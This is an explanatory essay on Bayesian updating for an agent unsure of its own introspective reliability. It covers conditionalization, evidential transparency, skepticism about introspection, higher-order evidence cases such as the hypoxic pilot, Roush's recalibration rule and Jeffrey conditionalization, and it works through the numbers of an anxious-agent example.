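# Bayesian updating when an agent is uncertain of its own introspective reliability

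## Conditionalization, introspective evidence and where doubt enters

Bayesian epistemology is a theory of rational belief in which beliefs come in degrees and new evidence changes those degrees by a fixed rule. The rule is usually stated for an agent that knows what evidence it has just received. This idealization is harmless for much of our evidence about the outside world, but less so when the evidence concerns the agent's own mind (whether it is anxious, what it is seeing, how sure it is of something) and the agent has reason to think it reads its mind badly. Philosophers disagree about how such an agent should revise its beliefs, and about whether the standard rule still describes what it does.

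### The rule and what it assumes

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two core norms for credences. Probabilism requires them to behave like probabilities: over a set of possibilities of which exactly one holds, they are never negative and they sum to 1, and the credence in a proposition is the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true. Conditionalization governs change. An agent that learns E and nothing more should set its new credence in any proposition A to its old credence in A on the supposition that E:

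p_new(A) = p_old(A | E) = p_old(A and E) / p_old(E), where p_old(E) is greater than 0.

Suppose a woman wakes up and, before opening the curtains, has a credence of 0.36 that it rained in the night and the street is wet, 0.04 that it rained and the street has dried, 0.09 that it didn't rain but street-cleaners have left the street wet, and 0.51 that there was no rain and the street is dry. Her credence in rain is therefore 0.40. She looks out and sees a wet street. To conditionalize on this, she drops the two dry-street possibilities to zero and rescales the other two by a common factor so that they sum to 1. They summed to 0.45, so her credence in rain becomes 0.36/0.45 = 0.80, and her credence in street-cleaners without rain becomes 0.09/0.45 = 0.20. The first remains four times as likely as the second, because both possibilities include a wet street and seeing one gives her no reason to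 change the ratio between them.

Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, distinguishes a proposition E from L(E), the proposition that E is the strongest thing the agent learned. (Learning here covers only what arrives from outside, before the agent reasons about it.) She proves that an agent will be certain that E is true if and only if L(E) is, for every E it might learn, exactly when two conditions hold: the propositions it might learn form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true, and it is certain that it learns only truths. An example shows why the two conditions are sufficient. Suppose a woman looking out of a window will learn either "the street is wet" or "the street is dry", which form a partition, and is certain that she learns only truths. If she learns "wet", the street is wet. Conversely, if the street is wet,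 she cannot have learned "dry", so she learned "wet". It therefore makes no difference whether she conditionalizes on the street being wet or on having learned that it is. Evidence of this sort is transparent, meaning that it always settles what the agent's total evidence is.

Transparency can easily fail. Schoenfield imagines the world throwing propositions at the agent from a bucket, and considers a bucket that contains both P and P-and-Q. The woman might notice only that the street is wet, or also that the gutters are running. These two possible pieces of evidence are compatible, so they cannot belong to the same partition. If she notices only the wet street, her evidence is compatible with her having noticed the gutters too, so it does not entail that the wet street is all she learned.

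Internalists and externalists about evidence disagree about whether a rational agent can be in that position. An internalist, as Gallow (2018) defines the term in *Updating for Externalists*, thinks that whenever e is your total evidence, your evidence entails that it is. An externalist thinks that e can be your total evidence without your evidence entailing this. Schwarz, in *Isaacs and Russell on updating without evidence*, argues that the standard picture requires a cognitive system that is perfectly sensitive to E, meaning that it is certain to update on E when E is true and certain not to when E is false, and that real agents have no such system.

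### Evidence about oneself, and two doubts

Introspective evidence is evidence about the agent's own mental or internal states, gained by whatever access it has to them. In people this access seems to work only in one's own case. Byrne points out in *Introspection and Evidence* that you find out a friend has an itch by watching his behaviour, looking for the insect bite or taking his word for it, but you need none of that to find out about your own. Spener (2015), in *Calibrating Introspection*, deliberately defines introspection loosely as a distinctively first-personal way of forming judgements. Neither description requires introspection to be accurate. According to *The Evil Demon in the Lab*, a paper on scepticism about self-knowledge, a judgement is introspective because of the way a person forms it, so it can involve inference and can be false.

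The state, the introspective verdict about it, and the agent's grasp of her own credences are three different things. For example, a person could be anxious while her introspection returns the verdict "not anxious". After taking in that verdict, she might have a credence of 0.4 that she is anxious. She may not know that this is her credence, and could instead believe she is nearly certain that she is calm.

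One doubt is that the verdict may misdescribe the state. This looks like ordinary uncertainty about an unreliable source, which Bayesians already know how to handle. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* gives a visual case. You have a credence of 0.5 that the wall in the next room is red. You go in, the wall looks red, and your credence rises. Then someone tells you that your colour vision does no better than chance in these conditions, and your credence falls back to 0.5. (Had you started at 0.8, it would have fallen back to 0.8.) Both changes come from conditionalizing on each piece of news as it arrives, with no special rule. Before you went in, your credence in "red" was already high given that the wall looks red, and 0.5 given that it looks red and your vision is useless. You conditionalize on "the wall looks red" as the reading of an instrument, and an introspective verdict can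 apparently play the same part. The paper acknowledges that some philosophers dislike this treatment of perception. One might like it even less for introspection, because it is not obvious that a person is aware of her pain through any such reading.

The other doubt is that after updating, the agent may not know what it learned or what it now believes. The instrument model offers little help, since it assumes that the agent already has the reading. One could add a second instrument that reports the first one's reading, but then the agent needs the second reading, and eventually conditionalization has to start from a proposition that the agent simply has. This doubt threatens the rule itself, because an agent that cannot tell which proposition it learned cannot check whether it has followed the rule. Worse, when E and L(E) are not equivalent, "conditionalize on what you learned" could mean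 conditionalizing on either one, and Schoenfield shows that the accuracy argument for conditionalization then no longer supports the familiar version, conditionalizing on E.

*Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst, 2024) describes an agent who becomes unsure of her own credences. She knows that if a coin lands heads she will become certain of it, and that if it lands tails her credence in heads will stay at 0.5. It lands tails. She doesn't infer tails from the fact that she is unsure, because she doesn't know that she is unsure. Her credence in heads is 0.5, and she knows that if the coin landed heads, she is certain of it. So she is only 50% confident that her credence in heads is 0.5.

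Zollman and Dorst call this agent non-introspective, in the technical sense that she is not certain what her own credences are. A person who is bad at recognizing her moods could still be introspective in this sense. On one reading of the case, the agent applies the rule correctly. If tails teaches her nothing, conditionalizing leaves her credence at 0.5. But she doesn't know that she learned nothing. If she did, she would know both her credence and how the coin fell. The case also violates Reflection, the principle that a present credence should equal the expected value of the future one.

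### How far to trust human introspection

The dispute about human introspection is mostly about the first doubt. Schwitzgebel (2007), the best-known pessimist, holds in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* that people make gross mistakes about their current conscious experience even when they reflect calmly and at length. In one of his examples, his wife remarks that he seems angry about doing the dishes again. He sincerely looks inward and finds no anger, but he is wrong. He says he usually is in such situations, because she reads his face better than he introspects.

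Another example concerns vision. Most people Schwitzgebel asks think they see a fairly wide stretch of their desk sharply at any one moment. But the eye picks out shape and colour precisely only within the central one or two degrees, about the width of a thumbnail at arm's length. Schwitzgebel grants that experience might be richer than what the eye picks out, so he has people attend to parts of their visual field without looking directly at them. Most of them decide that the clear region is tiny and always shifting, and that they were wrong before. Even if their second opinion is the mistaken one, they have still made an error in introspection.

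He also reports a 2002 poll of professional philosophers of mind who had spent a week of a summer seminar on questions that included whether thinking has an experiential character of its own, over and above images and feelings. Seventeen said that it does and eight disagreed. Unless their inner lives differ enormously, some of them were badly wrong about what they had been experiencing all week.

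It is unclear how much this establishes about a judgement like "I am anxious". The seminar question is general and theoretical, and may be harder than any question about a present mood. The anger case is much closer, but it is one anecdote and depends on the wife being right. Schwitzgebel accepts that it is hard to go far wrong about a vivid pain or a single bright colour in the centre of vision, though he thinks that judging introspection by those cases biases the assessment in its favour. He explains people's confidence by saying that nobody ever catches our mistakes about our own experience, so nothing checks our confidence, which seems plausible.

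<!-- Correction to the last sentence above: for "seems plausible to me-free scrutiny: nobody" read "is plausible: nobody". -->

It is easier to show that people make some introspective mistakes than to show how many they make. *The Evil Demon in the Lab* retells a case from Rogers Albritton in which members of a fraternity show a student a razor, blindfold him and tell him that they are about to draw it across his throat. He feels something and for a moment believes that he is in pain. Then he realizes that the sensation is one of cold, because they used an icicle. A defender of infallible introspection can reply that the first belief was not introspective, since it rested on what the others had told him. But suppose the student also judges, by introspection, that he reached his belief by introspection. On the defender's own account, that second judgement is false, so the student has still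 made an introspective mistake.

Spener accepts that introspection often goes wrong but finds it incredible that it always does. She wants a better reason for this moderate scepticism than common sense, and she finds one in people's practical abilities. A birdwatcher focuses her binoculars by judging whether things still look fuzzy, and a diner picks the right size of pizza by judging how hungry he feels. People can do these things repeatedly partly because their introspective judgements are good. Spener proposes that it is rational to trust such judgements where trusting them helps to explain an ability of this kind.

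The pizza case is weaker than the binoculars case. *The Evil Demon in the Lab* describes an experiment in which people whose soup bowls slowly refilled without their knowledge ate 73% more than people with ordinary bowls, yet rated their hunger and fullness about the same. The lead researcher, Brian Wansink, has since faced serious criticism of his methods, though the paper cites similar results from other laboratories. Spener does not claim that the ability is fine-grained, and she is happy to change examples. Her proposal helps us decide which kinds of judgement to trust, but it does not give the error rates a Bayesian needs.

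In *On the Unreliability of Introspection*, by contrast, Smithies grants for the sake of argument that introspective beliefs are unreliable, but denies that the evidence behind them is. He distinguishes brute errors, which are false beliefs properly based on one's evidence, as when a good illusion deceives someone, from basing errors, which are false beliefs not properly based on one's evidence. On his "simple theory", an experience itself justifies the belief that you have it, so you have introspective justification to believe that you have an experience if and only if you do. This makes introspective brute errors impossible. A student who mistakes an ice cube for a hot poker has justification to believe that his neck feels cold, but fails to use it.

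Smithies accepts the theory's awkward consequence that, in a deadlocked dispute like the one at the seminar, the side that happens to be right has the better justification, at least by ideal standards. A reliabilist, who ties justification to the reliability of the process that forms a belief, will reject the theory outright. Giustina and Kriegel (2017), in *Fact-Introspection, Thing-Introspection, and Inner Awareness*, also resist the step from unreliable introspection to unjustified belief, arguing that it risks conflating two kinds of introspection.

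For a Bayesian, Smithies' reply shifts the problem to whether the agent has responded to its evidence. If the anxiety itself is the evidence, an agent that conditionalized on its evidence would be certain of being anxious whenever it was. But the agent cannot always tell whether it has responded to its evidence, which is close to the second doubt.

### The anxious agent

A single example will serve to compare the proposals. An agent has a prior credence of 0.3 that it is anxious. If it is anxious, introspection returns the verdict "anxious" with probability 0.9 (the hit rate). If it is not, introspection returns that verdict anyway with probability 0.2 (the false-alarm rate). The agent knows both figures. Before it introspects, its credences are these:

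| | Verdict "anxious" | Verdict "not anxious" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Not anxious | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

The example is simpler than real introspection. Its agent always receives a verdict, whereas Schwitzgebel counts blank perplexity as a second way of being unreliable. The example also assumes one fixed pair of error rates. *Introspection, What?* (Schwitzgebel 2011) describes introspection as a shifting collection of processes, so it would be risky to apply the error rates for anxiety to hunger, or even those for one bout of anxiety to the next. As described, the agent faces only the first doubt. It also faces the second if it can be unsure which verdict it received or what its credence in being anxious has become.

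The simplest answer is that the agent should conditionalize on its introspective verdict, as it would on the reading of a thermometer with known error rates. Those who think that introspection makes nothing certain can use Jeffrey conditionalization, which applies when experience shifts the credences over a partition (Gallow, *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*). *Superconditioning* (2024) represents such shifts as conditionalization in a more finely divided space of possibilities. Many externalists hold that the agent should conditionalize on whatever it learned, even if it cannot tell what that was. If expected accuracy is the test of a rational update, Schoenfield's result favours auto-epistemic conditionalization, on which an agent that learns E conditionalizes on the proposition that it learned E. Another proposal is that the agent should choose its update plan in advance, allowing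 for the mistakes it is likely to make in carrying it out. Zollman and Dorst allow that a coherent agent can remain unsure of its own credences, so long as it does not reliably act on them.

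## Conditionalizing on what introspection reports

When an agent that treats introspection as a thermometer looks inward, it learns that the verdict was "anxious", not that it is anxious. If it conditionalized on being anxious instead, it would jump to a credence of 1 and, by its own estimates, be wrong in about a third of the cases where the verdict is "anxious" (0.14 out of 0.41). Because conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1, it would also remain certain even if it later learned that its introspection had been useless.

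### The formula

Write p for the agent's prior credence that it is anxious, h for the hit rate and f for the false-alarm rate. The verdict "anxious" can come about in two ways. Either the agent is anxious and introspection detects it, which has probability p × h, or the agent is not anxious and introspection raises a false alarm, which has probability (1 − p) × f. Conditionalizing on the verdict therefore gives:

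new credence in being anxious = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

With p = 0.3, h = 0.9 and f = 0.2, this is 0.27/0.41, or about 0.66. For the verdict "not anxious", the probability of anxiety is 0.03/0.59, or about 0.05. For a given prior, the update on "anxious" depends only on the ratio of h to f, here 4.5. An agent that detects only 45% of its anxious episodes but has a false-alarm rate of only 10% would therefore also reach 0.66. If h equals f, the verdict leaves the probability of anxiety unchanged, and if h is less than f, the verdict "anxious" lowers it.

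*Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* gives the formula for an instrument that is equally reliable whichever answer is true, so that h is some number r and f is 1 − r. If such an instrument does no better than chance, r = 0.5 and the formula returns the prior. When the two error rates differ, an instrument can be right half the time and still be informative. An agent with a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.67 gets about half its verdicts right, but the verdict "anxious" would still raise its credence that it is anxious from 0.3 to about 0.37. Its credence returns to exactly 0.3 only if it learns that the verdict is equally likely whether or not it is anxious.

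The agent can conditionalize on such news only if it allowed for the possibility beforehand. Suppose it had a credence of 0.1 that its introspection was jammed, in which case the verdict is "anxious" half the time whatever its state. The rates of 0.9 and 0.2 are then averages of the rates when introspection is working, 0.94 and 0.17, and when it is jammed, 0.5 and 0.5. The verdict raises the agent's credence that it is anxious to 0.66, as before. If the agent then learns that its introspection was jammed, its credence returns to 0.3. If it learns instead that its introspection was working, its credence rises to about 0.71. Its final credence would be the same if it learned about its introspection before the verdict.

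This assumes that a jam is equally likely whether or not the agent is anxious, which may well be false of people, since strong anxiety could impair introspection. If a jam has probability 0.2 when the agent is anxious and 0.1 when it is not, then learning of the jam is evidence of anxiety, and ordinary conditionalization lowers the agent's credence only to 0.06/0.13, or about 0.46.

The main argument for the instrument model is that it lets the agent trust introspection to any degree, and revise that trust later, using only conditionalization. It also makes the evidence transparent, since the possible verdicts form a partition and an agent that can tell which verdict it received learns only truths about them. If we said instead that the agent learns its state, it would sometimes "learn" something false.

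Error here is the squared difference between the agent's credence that it is anxious and the truth, which is 1 if it is anxious and 0 if not. An agent that ignores introspection and keeps its credence at 0.3 has an expected error of 0.21. An agent that treats every verdict as certain has an expected error of 0.17, and one that conditionalizes on the verdict has an expected error of about 0.12.

The agent could update on an inclination to judge "I am anxious", so long as it can notice the inclination without already treating the judgement as true. The model therefore doesn't require an inner appearance, which offers a response to the remaining worry that people are not aware of their own states through any reading.

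### Misregistering the verdict

So far the agent has known for certain which verdict it received. Now suppose it misreads the verdict 10% of the time, registering "anxious" when the verdict was "not anxious" or the reverse.

If the agent is anxious, it can register "anxious" because introspection returned that verdict and the agent read it correctly (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), or because introspection missed the anxiety and the agent misread the verdict (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). The combined hit rate is 0.82. If the agent is not anxious, the two probabilities are 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the false-alarm rate is 0.26. Putting these rates into the same formula gives 0.246/0.428, or about 0.57. This is the agent's confidence that it is anxious after conditionalizing on having registered "anxious". It would be about 0.66 if the agent were certain of the verdict.

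Further layers with the same 10% error rate have the same kind of effect:

| Extra layers | Registers "anxious" when anxious | Registers "anxious" when not anxious | Credence after registering "anxious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

However many layers there are, the agent needs only the probability of the final registration if it is anxious and the probability of that registration if it is not. It finds each by adding up the probabilities of all the routes from the state to that registration. The errors don't have to be symmetrical or independent of one another. Any finite stack of layers is therefore equivalent to a single, less reliable instrument, provided the last layer is transparent, meaning that the agent is certain what it finally registered.

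Unlike a finite stack, an infinite one has no final registration for the agent to conditionalize on, so the agent has no way to use the credence we can calculate for it. If every layer has a 10% error rate, that credence falls towards the agent's prior of 0.3 as layers are added. If the error rates shrink fast enough (10%, then 1%, then 0.1% and so on), it levels off near 0.57, so infinitely many layers of doubt need not cancel the evidence.

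This leads to the regress objection that if each doubt is a reason to retreat to a further reading, it seems arbitrary to stop at any of them. One practical reply is that a final layer with a 1% error rate would lower the original 0.66 only to 0.65, so an agent that treats a very reliable layer as perfect makes only a small error. I think this justifies assuming transparency for most modelling purposes, though it doesn't show that the assumption is true.

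<!-- -->

Another reply limits how far the instrument model extends. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* considers a regress about reasoning, in which someone who has learned a reading needs a new instrument to find out which credences the reading supports. It replies that we can model some complex reasoning as a reading without modelling every inference that way. Applied to introspection, this would mean that an agent can doubt its verdicts about anxiety without having to doubt that it has just formed one. In *Second Guessing*, Roush also claims that her framework for evidence about one's own judgement gives a principled way to know when to stop.

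An agent can be certain at the last layer while having doubts at lower ones, which helps the defender. Carr (2019), in *A modesty proposal*, describes a woman who looks at a clock without minute marks and cannot tell exactly what evidence it has given her. Carr then supposes that she has a second, introspective learning experience whose possible outcomes form a partition. She can then become certain what her credences are while remaining unsure what evidence produced them. The example shows that such an agent is coherent, but not that human introspection ever provides the second step.

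### Doubting one's reasoning

Doubt about one's own reasoning is harder to treat in this way than other kinds of self-doubt. *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence* (Schoenfield 2018) adapts a case from Adam Elga in which a pilot, Aisha, wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She reads her dials, gauges and maps, and knows that this evidence, E, supports one answer or the other to degree 0.99. After complicated calculations she concludes that she has enough, which is what E in fact supports. Then she realizes that her altitude puts her at great risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning. Pilots who do this kind of reasoning at this altitude reach the correct conclusion only half the time.

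The news about hypoxia is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about whether Aisha has responded well to her other evidence. Calibrationists say her credence should drop to 0.5, even if her reasoning was perfect. Steadfasters say it should stay at 0.99, because facts about her mind have no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank.

Schoenfield shows that conditionalization doesn't handle this case as easily as it handles the jammed introspection. The case therefore differs from ordinary undercutting defeat, in which new information undermines the link between the evidence and the conclusion, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* observes that the two can look alike at first. On Sunday, the day before the flight, Aisha is 0.99 confident that there will be enough fuel, supposing that the instruments will read E. She should be just as confident if she also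 supposes that her reasoning will be impaired on Monday, since the state of her brain has no effect on the fuel and gives her no evidence about it beyond E. So on Monday, if she conditionalizes, she stays at 0.99, as the steadfaster says she should.

The anxious agent's prior credences are different because the verdict is evidence of anxiety only if introspection tends to detect anxiety. How often it does so is a fact about the world that the agent can have opinions about in advance, just as it can about a thermometer's reliability. A jam breaks the connection between the verdict and the state, but Aisha's reasoning plays no part in connecting the dials to the fuel. An ideal Bayesian has worked out what every possible reading would support before looking at any of them, so on Sunday she already has no need for Monday's reasoning.

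The contrast depends on taking the verdict, not the anxiety, as the agent's evidence. On Smithies' simple theory, the experience itself is the evidence. The agent's prior credence that it is anxious, given that it is anxious, is 1, and it stays at 1 even if we also suppose that the agent's introspection is jammed. The anxious agent is then in Aisha's position. It has conclusive evidence but may be unable to use it, and news about its introspection is irrelevant to what the evidence supports. Anyone who wants to handle doubts about introspection by conditionalizing therefore has to reject the simple theory, or at least not use it to decide what the agent conditionalizes on.

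### Should the pilot lose confidence?

In *Higher-Order Evidence*, Christensen (2010) defends the loss of confidence with a case in which the original evidence is a matter of logic. A volunteer for an experiment sips a coffee and answers a practice question: if all bulls are fierce, and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, what follows? He is extremely confident that Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenters then tell him that the coffee contained a drug that makes 80% of people get such puzzles wrong almost always, even though they feel normal. His confidence drops sharply, and Christensen thinks this is rational.

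The volunteer's information about the drug gives her reason to doubt her answer to the puzzle, but it gives no such reason to a friend who knows all the same things. Evidence doesn't usually depend in this way on who is thinking about it. Christensen also denies that only poor reasoners need to worry about such evidence. A cognitively perfect agent could receive strong but misleading evidence that someone had drugged her, and being perfect doesn't entitle her to ignore it. If she responds to it, however, she can no longer believe what logic supports, even though she fully understands the logic. In a later interview with 3:16 AM, Christensen describes higher-order evidence as evidence about the reliability of one's thinking, which is closer to how we talk about instruments.

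Christensen recognizes that his verdict fits badly with conditionalization. To repair this, he suggests that what Aisha learns may be the self-locating claim "my reasoning is impaired now", rather than the claim that Aisha's reasoning is impaired on Monday. Even on Sunday, she might think that being impaired now would be a reason to lower her credence in having enough fuel given E. If that conditional credence is 0.5, then when she conditionalizes on "I am impaired now" on Monday, her credence becomes 0.5.

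Darren Bradley's work on self-locating belief seems to support this. According to Schoenfield, Bradley held in 2011 that we should conditionalize on self-locating information when it is a genuine discovery, but not when a belief changes merely because time has passed. Finding out that you are hypoxic is a discovery in this sense, but watching a clock go from 2:30 to 2:31 is not.

Schoenfield replies that this is the wrong test if we care about accuracy. Suppose you think on Sunday that if a café is open today, it is probably open on national holidays too. Learning on Monday that the café is "open today" tells you nothing about holidays, although the words are the same. What you learn on Monday has to be true when you work out your plan, and "I am impaired now" was not true of Aisha on Sunday. To maximize expected accuracy, she should conditionalize on the fact that she learned this self-locating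 proposition on Monday. If her information is accurate, that fact amounts to the instruments reading E and her reasoning being impaired on Monday, and her credence is again 0.99.

So calibrationists have to accept that, before the flight, Aisha should expect to be more accurate if she ignores the news about hypoxia than if she responds to it as they recommend. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* counts Bradley's *Bayesianism and Self-Doubt* (2021) both among the works that defend the loss of confidence that calibrationists recommend and among those that point out how hard it is to fit into the standard Bayesian framework. Schoenfield's 2018 defence assesses a plan by what would happen if Aisha adopted it, given that she might carry it out badly, rather than by what would happen if she carried it out.

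### Why not treat reasoning as an instrument too?

If an ideal prior makes Aisha's reasoning superfluous, the obvious remedy is a less opinionated prior. She could start with a credence of 0.5 that E supports "enough fuel" and 0.5 that it supports "not enough". She reasons, judges that E supports "enough", and conditionalizes on having made that judgement. She then learns about the hypoxia, which makes the judgement worthless, and returns to 0.5. Her credence that there is enough fuel changes accordingly, because it should equal her expectation of the rational credence given E. If the rational credence is either 0.99 or 0.01, and she gives each an even chance, her credence should be 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5.

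*Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* points out that, by the same calculation, the rational credence on E alone, before Aisha judges anything, is 0.5, although the case stipulates that E strongly supports one answer. The instrumentalist could drop the stipulation and say that E supports "enough fuel" only together with Aisha's judgement. But her judgement was that E supports "enough fuel". If she understands the theory, she knows that this is false, so she can hardly make the judgement, and she had no reason to think beforehand that it had an even chance of being true.

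Treating reasoning as an instrument creates a problem because rationality is both what the instrument measures and the standard for responding to the measurement. This problem doesn't arise for introspection of anxiety, which measures anxiety. The agent can ask how confident to be after the verdict "anxious" without changing whether it was anxious. The argument against treating reasoning as an instrument therefore doesn't rule out treating introspection as one, unless the agent tries to use introspection to find out what its own evidence makes it rational to believe.

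The paper then sketches a way to keep the instrument model for reasoning by giving Aisha two sets of credences. She would express her reflective credences after careful thought and her instantaneous credences at once. In her instantaneous credences, she starts out agnostic about E and treats the outcome of reflection as an expert's opinion. When she learns about the hypoxia, she stops trusting the expert, and her instantaneous credence in E returns to 0.5 by ordinary conditionalization.

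Her reflective credences change too, but not by conditionalization. The paper compares them to the opinions you would have after reading every piece of paper within reach. If someone moves a newspaper out of reach, those opinions change even though you have learned nothing. Likewise, hypoxia puts the results of good reasoning out of reach. This makes doubt about reasoning rather like doubt about introspection, in that one part of the agent's mind reads off another. The paper offers this sketch as an explanation of what people do when they lose confidence in this way, not as a theory of what an ideal agent should do.

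Carr distinguishes doubt about what one's credences are from doubt about whether they are rational. In one of her examples, Jane has a credence of 0.5 in a hypothesis when a reliable friend tells her that her tea almost certainly contained agnosticillin. This drug makes people's credences too high or too low for their evidence, but doesn't affect their ability to tell what their credences are. Jane's introspection is perfect, but she should now be unsure whether 0.5 is rational. She has no more reason to think it too high than too low, so she has no reason to change it. The anxious agent, by contrast, can be certain that 0.66 is the right response to the verdict but unsure of its own state.

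Carr uses the case to support "modesty", the thesis that ideally rational agents can be uncertain of their own rationality. She argues that the usual accuracy framework rules out modesty only because of how it represents the choice between ways of updating, and she offers another representation that permits modesty without requiring it.

### Correcting one's own credence

Roush (2017), in *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, takes the agent's existing credence as the reading. She measures a person's reliability with a calibration curve, which gives the objective probability that a proposition is true when the person believes it to a given degree. Her rule is that if your credence in q is x, and q has an objective probability of y when your credence in it is x, your new credence in q should be y:

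P(q | P(q) = x and PR(q | P(q) = x) = y) = y

Here P is the person's credence and PR is the objective probability. The argument for the rule combines coherence with a version of the Principal Principle, according to which our credences should match what we take the objective probabilities to be. The person then moves from the old credence to the new one by conditionalizing.

In the earlier example, Schwitzgebel stands at the sink and finds no anger in himself. Suppose he is 0.9 confident that he is not angry, but is right only 30% of the time when he is that confident. By Roush's rule, his credence that he is not angry should be 0.3, and his credence that he is angry should be 0.7. He still uses his introspection, because his initial confidence determines which point on the calibration curve applies. Psychologists can investigate this curve. Roush notes that on average people are overconfident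 when their confidence is high and underconfident when it is low, so learning about one's reliability can sometimes justify becoming more confident.

Usually we know much less about our own curve than this. For hypoxia, Roush supposes that half of the people at 10,500 feet are affected, so the pilot is 50% sure her calculation was reliable. Her new credence is half the credence she should have if she was reliable plus half the credence she should have if she was not. If she began at 0.99 and would drop to 0.5 on learning that she was unreliable, the result is 0.745. This is higher than the calibrationist's 0.5 for Aisha because Roush's pilot has an even chance of not being impaired at all, whereas Aisha knows that pilots in her situation reach the right answer half the time.

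It isn't clear that this avoids Schoenfield's problem about Sunday. The Principal Principle needs restrictions, as Roush acknowledges, because someone can have evidence about q that should override its known objective probability. Aisha's instrument readings look like such evidence for an agent that has already worked out what they support. Roush's rule is most convincing when the agent's evidence bears on the question only through the credence it produced. A person wondering whether he is angry is often in that position, since he has no instrument readings to recheck.

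The rule also takes the agent's credence as an input, so it again matters whether the agent knows what it believes. Roush doesn't require the agent to be certain of its own credence. In her standard example the agent is 0.99 sure of it, and Roush (2016) argues in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs* that even a gross failure to know one's beliefs need not expose one to a sure loss. But when she calculates the pilot's new credence, she assumes that the pilot knows her original one perfectly. Without that assumption, the pilot would also need a credence about what her original credence was, whereas the weighted average takes the original credence as given.

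## Updating without becoming certain of any introspective fact

The agent in the instrument model always ends up certain of something, even if only of which verdict it finally registered, however many layers of error the model allows for. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought that experience often gives us no such certainty. *The Art of Learning*, by Konek, discusses Jeffrey's example of a histopathologist who looks at stained cells through a microscope and becomes, say, 80% confident that a tumour is of a particular type. Her training has made her sensitive to certain features of the cells, but she may not know which ones, so she has no proposition about them to conditionalize on. Introspection could easily work the same way. A woman might look inward and become more confident that she is anxious, but be unable to name anything she has learned that would explain the change.

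Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio, in *Not So Phenomenal!*, offer another reason to doubt that introspection gives certainty. If two experiences are similar enough, a person can't tell which of them she is having, so she shouldn't be certain even of how things seem to her.

### Jeffrey's rule

Suppose experience changes an agent's credences over a partition E1, ..., En to the new values w1, ..., wn, without making any cell of the partition certain. Jeffrey conditionalization gives its new credence in any proposition A:

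p_new(A) = p_old(A | E1) × w1 + ... + p_old(A | En) × wn

For each cell, the agent works out how confident it used to be in A supposing that cell was true, then averages the results using the new weights. Ordinary conditionalization is the special case in which one weight is 1.

Take the anxious agent again, and suppose introspection raises its credence in being anxious from 0.3 to 0.66. Its credence that it will have a bad night is 0.7 conditional on being anxious and 0.2 conditional on not being anxious. Before introspection, its overall credence in a bad night is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.35. Afterwards it is 0.66 × 0.7 + 0.34 × 0.2, or about 0.53.

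As Konek explains, the rule follows from the probability axioms if two conditions hold. The agent must take the new weights at face value, and its credences conditional on each cell must stay the same, a condition called rigidity. Here, rigidity means that introspection changes how likely the agent thinks it is that it is anxious, but not how likely it thinks anxious people are to sleep badly. If both conditions hold, 0.53 is the only coherent answer.

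An agent that conditionalized on the verdict "anxious" would also reach 0.53, provided the verdict is evidence about the coming night only because it is evidence about anxiety. So an agent that can't say what its introspective verdict was may still end up with the same credences as one that can.

### What fixes the 0.66?

The rule takes the 0.66 as given. Miller's *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning* distinguishes exogenous revisions, which experience produces before the rule applies, from endogenous revisions, which follow from applying the rule. The move from 0.3 to 0.66 is exogenous, and the move from 0.35 to 0.53 is endogenous. An agent that panicked and jumped to 0.99 would also comply with the rule, as long as it raised its credence in a bad night to about 0.70.

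Jeffrey was content with this. He thought that turning experience into sensible weights was a skill people learn in the laboratory or on the job, and that formal epistemology had nothing to contribute to it. Christensen objected in 1992 that this leaves an important part of justification outside the theory. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio call the rule almost vacuous unless we constrain its inputs, because we could otherwise choose the finest possible partition and assign the new credences directly.

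The experience alone can't fix the final credence, because that also depends on the agent's prior. Two agents might have the same experience, one with a prior credence of 0.3 that it is anxious and the other with a prior of 0.01. With the same error rates as before, the first should reach 0.66 and the second only about 0.04. Hartry Field suggested in 1978 that the experience should instead fix how much the odds change. Going from 0.3 to 0.66 multiplies the odds of being anxious by 4.5, and the same factor takes 0.01 to about 0.04.

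Konek recounts Daniel Garber's objection to this proposal. If the agent looks inward again a moment later and has exactly the same experience, multiplying the odds by 4.5 again would raise its credence to 0.90. A third look would raise it to about 0.97, although the later looks have taught the agent almost nothing. How much the odds should change therefore depends on what the agent already knows, including what it found when it last looked.

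### The drug that changes nothing

In 2009 Jonathan Weisberg raised a problem for Jeffrey's rule itself. Gallow (2014), in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism*, illustrates it with Sabeen, who sees what looks like a red cube and becomes confident that it is red. Then she notices a trick light that can make things appear any colour. She should lose that confidence, but under Jeffrey's rule she can't if she updated on whether the cube is red.

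The same thing happens with introspection. Suppose the anxious agent has a credence of 0.1 that it took a drug that scrambles introspection, so that what it finds when it introspects has nothing to do with whether it is anxious. The drug doesn't cause or relieve anxiety, so before introspecting, the agent's credence that it took the drug is 0.1 whether it supposes that it is anxious or not.

It then introspects, and its credence in being anxious rises to 0.66. By rigidity, its credence that it took the drug remains 0.1, both conditional on being anxious and conditional on not being anxious. Its credence is now 0.66 × 0.1 = 0.066 that it is drugged and anxious, and 0.34 × 0.1 = 0.034 that it is drugged and not anxious.

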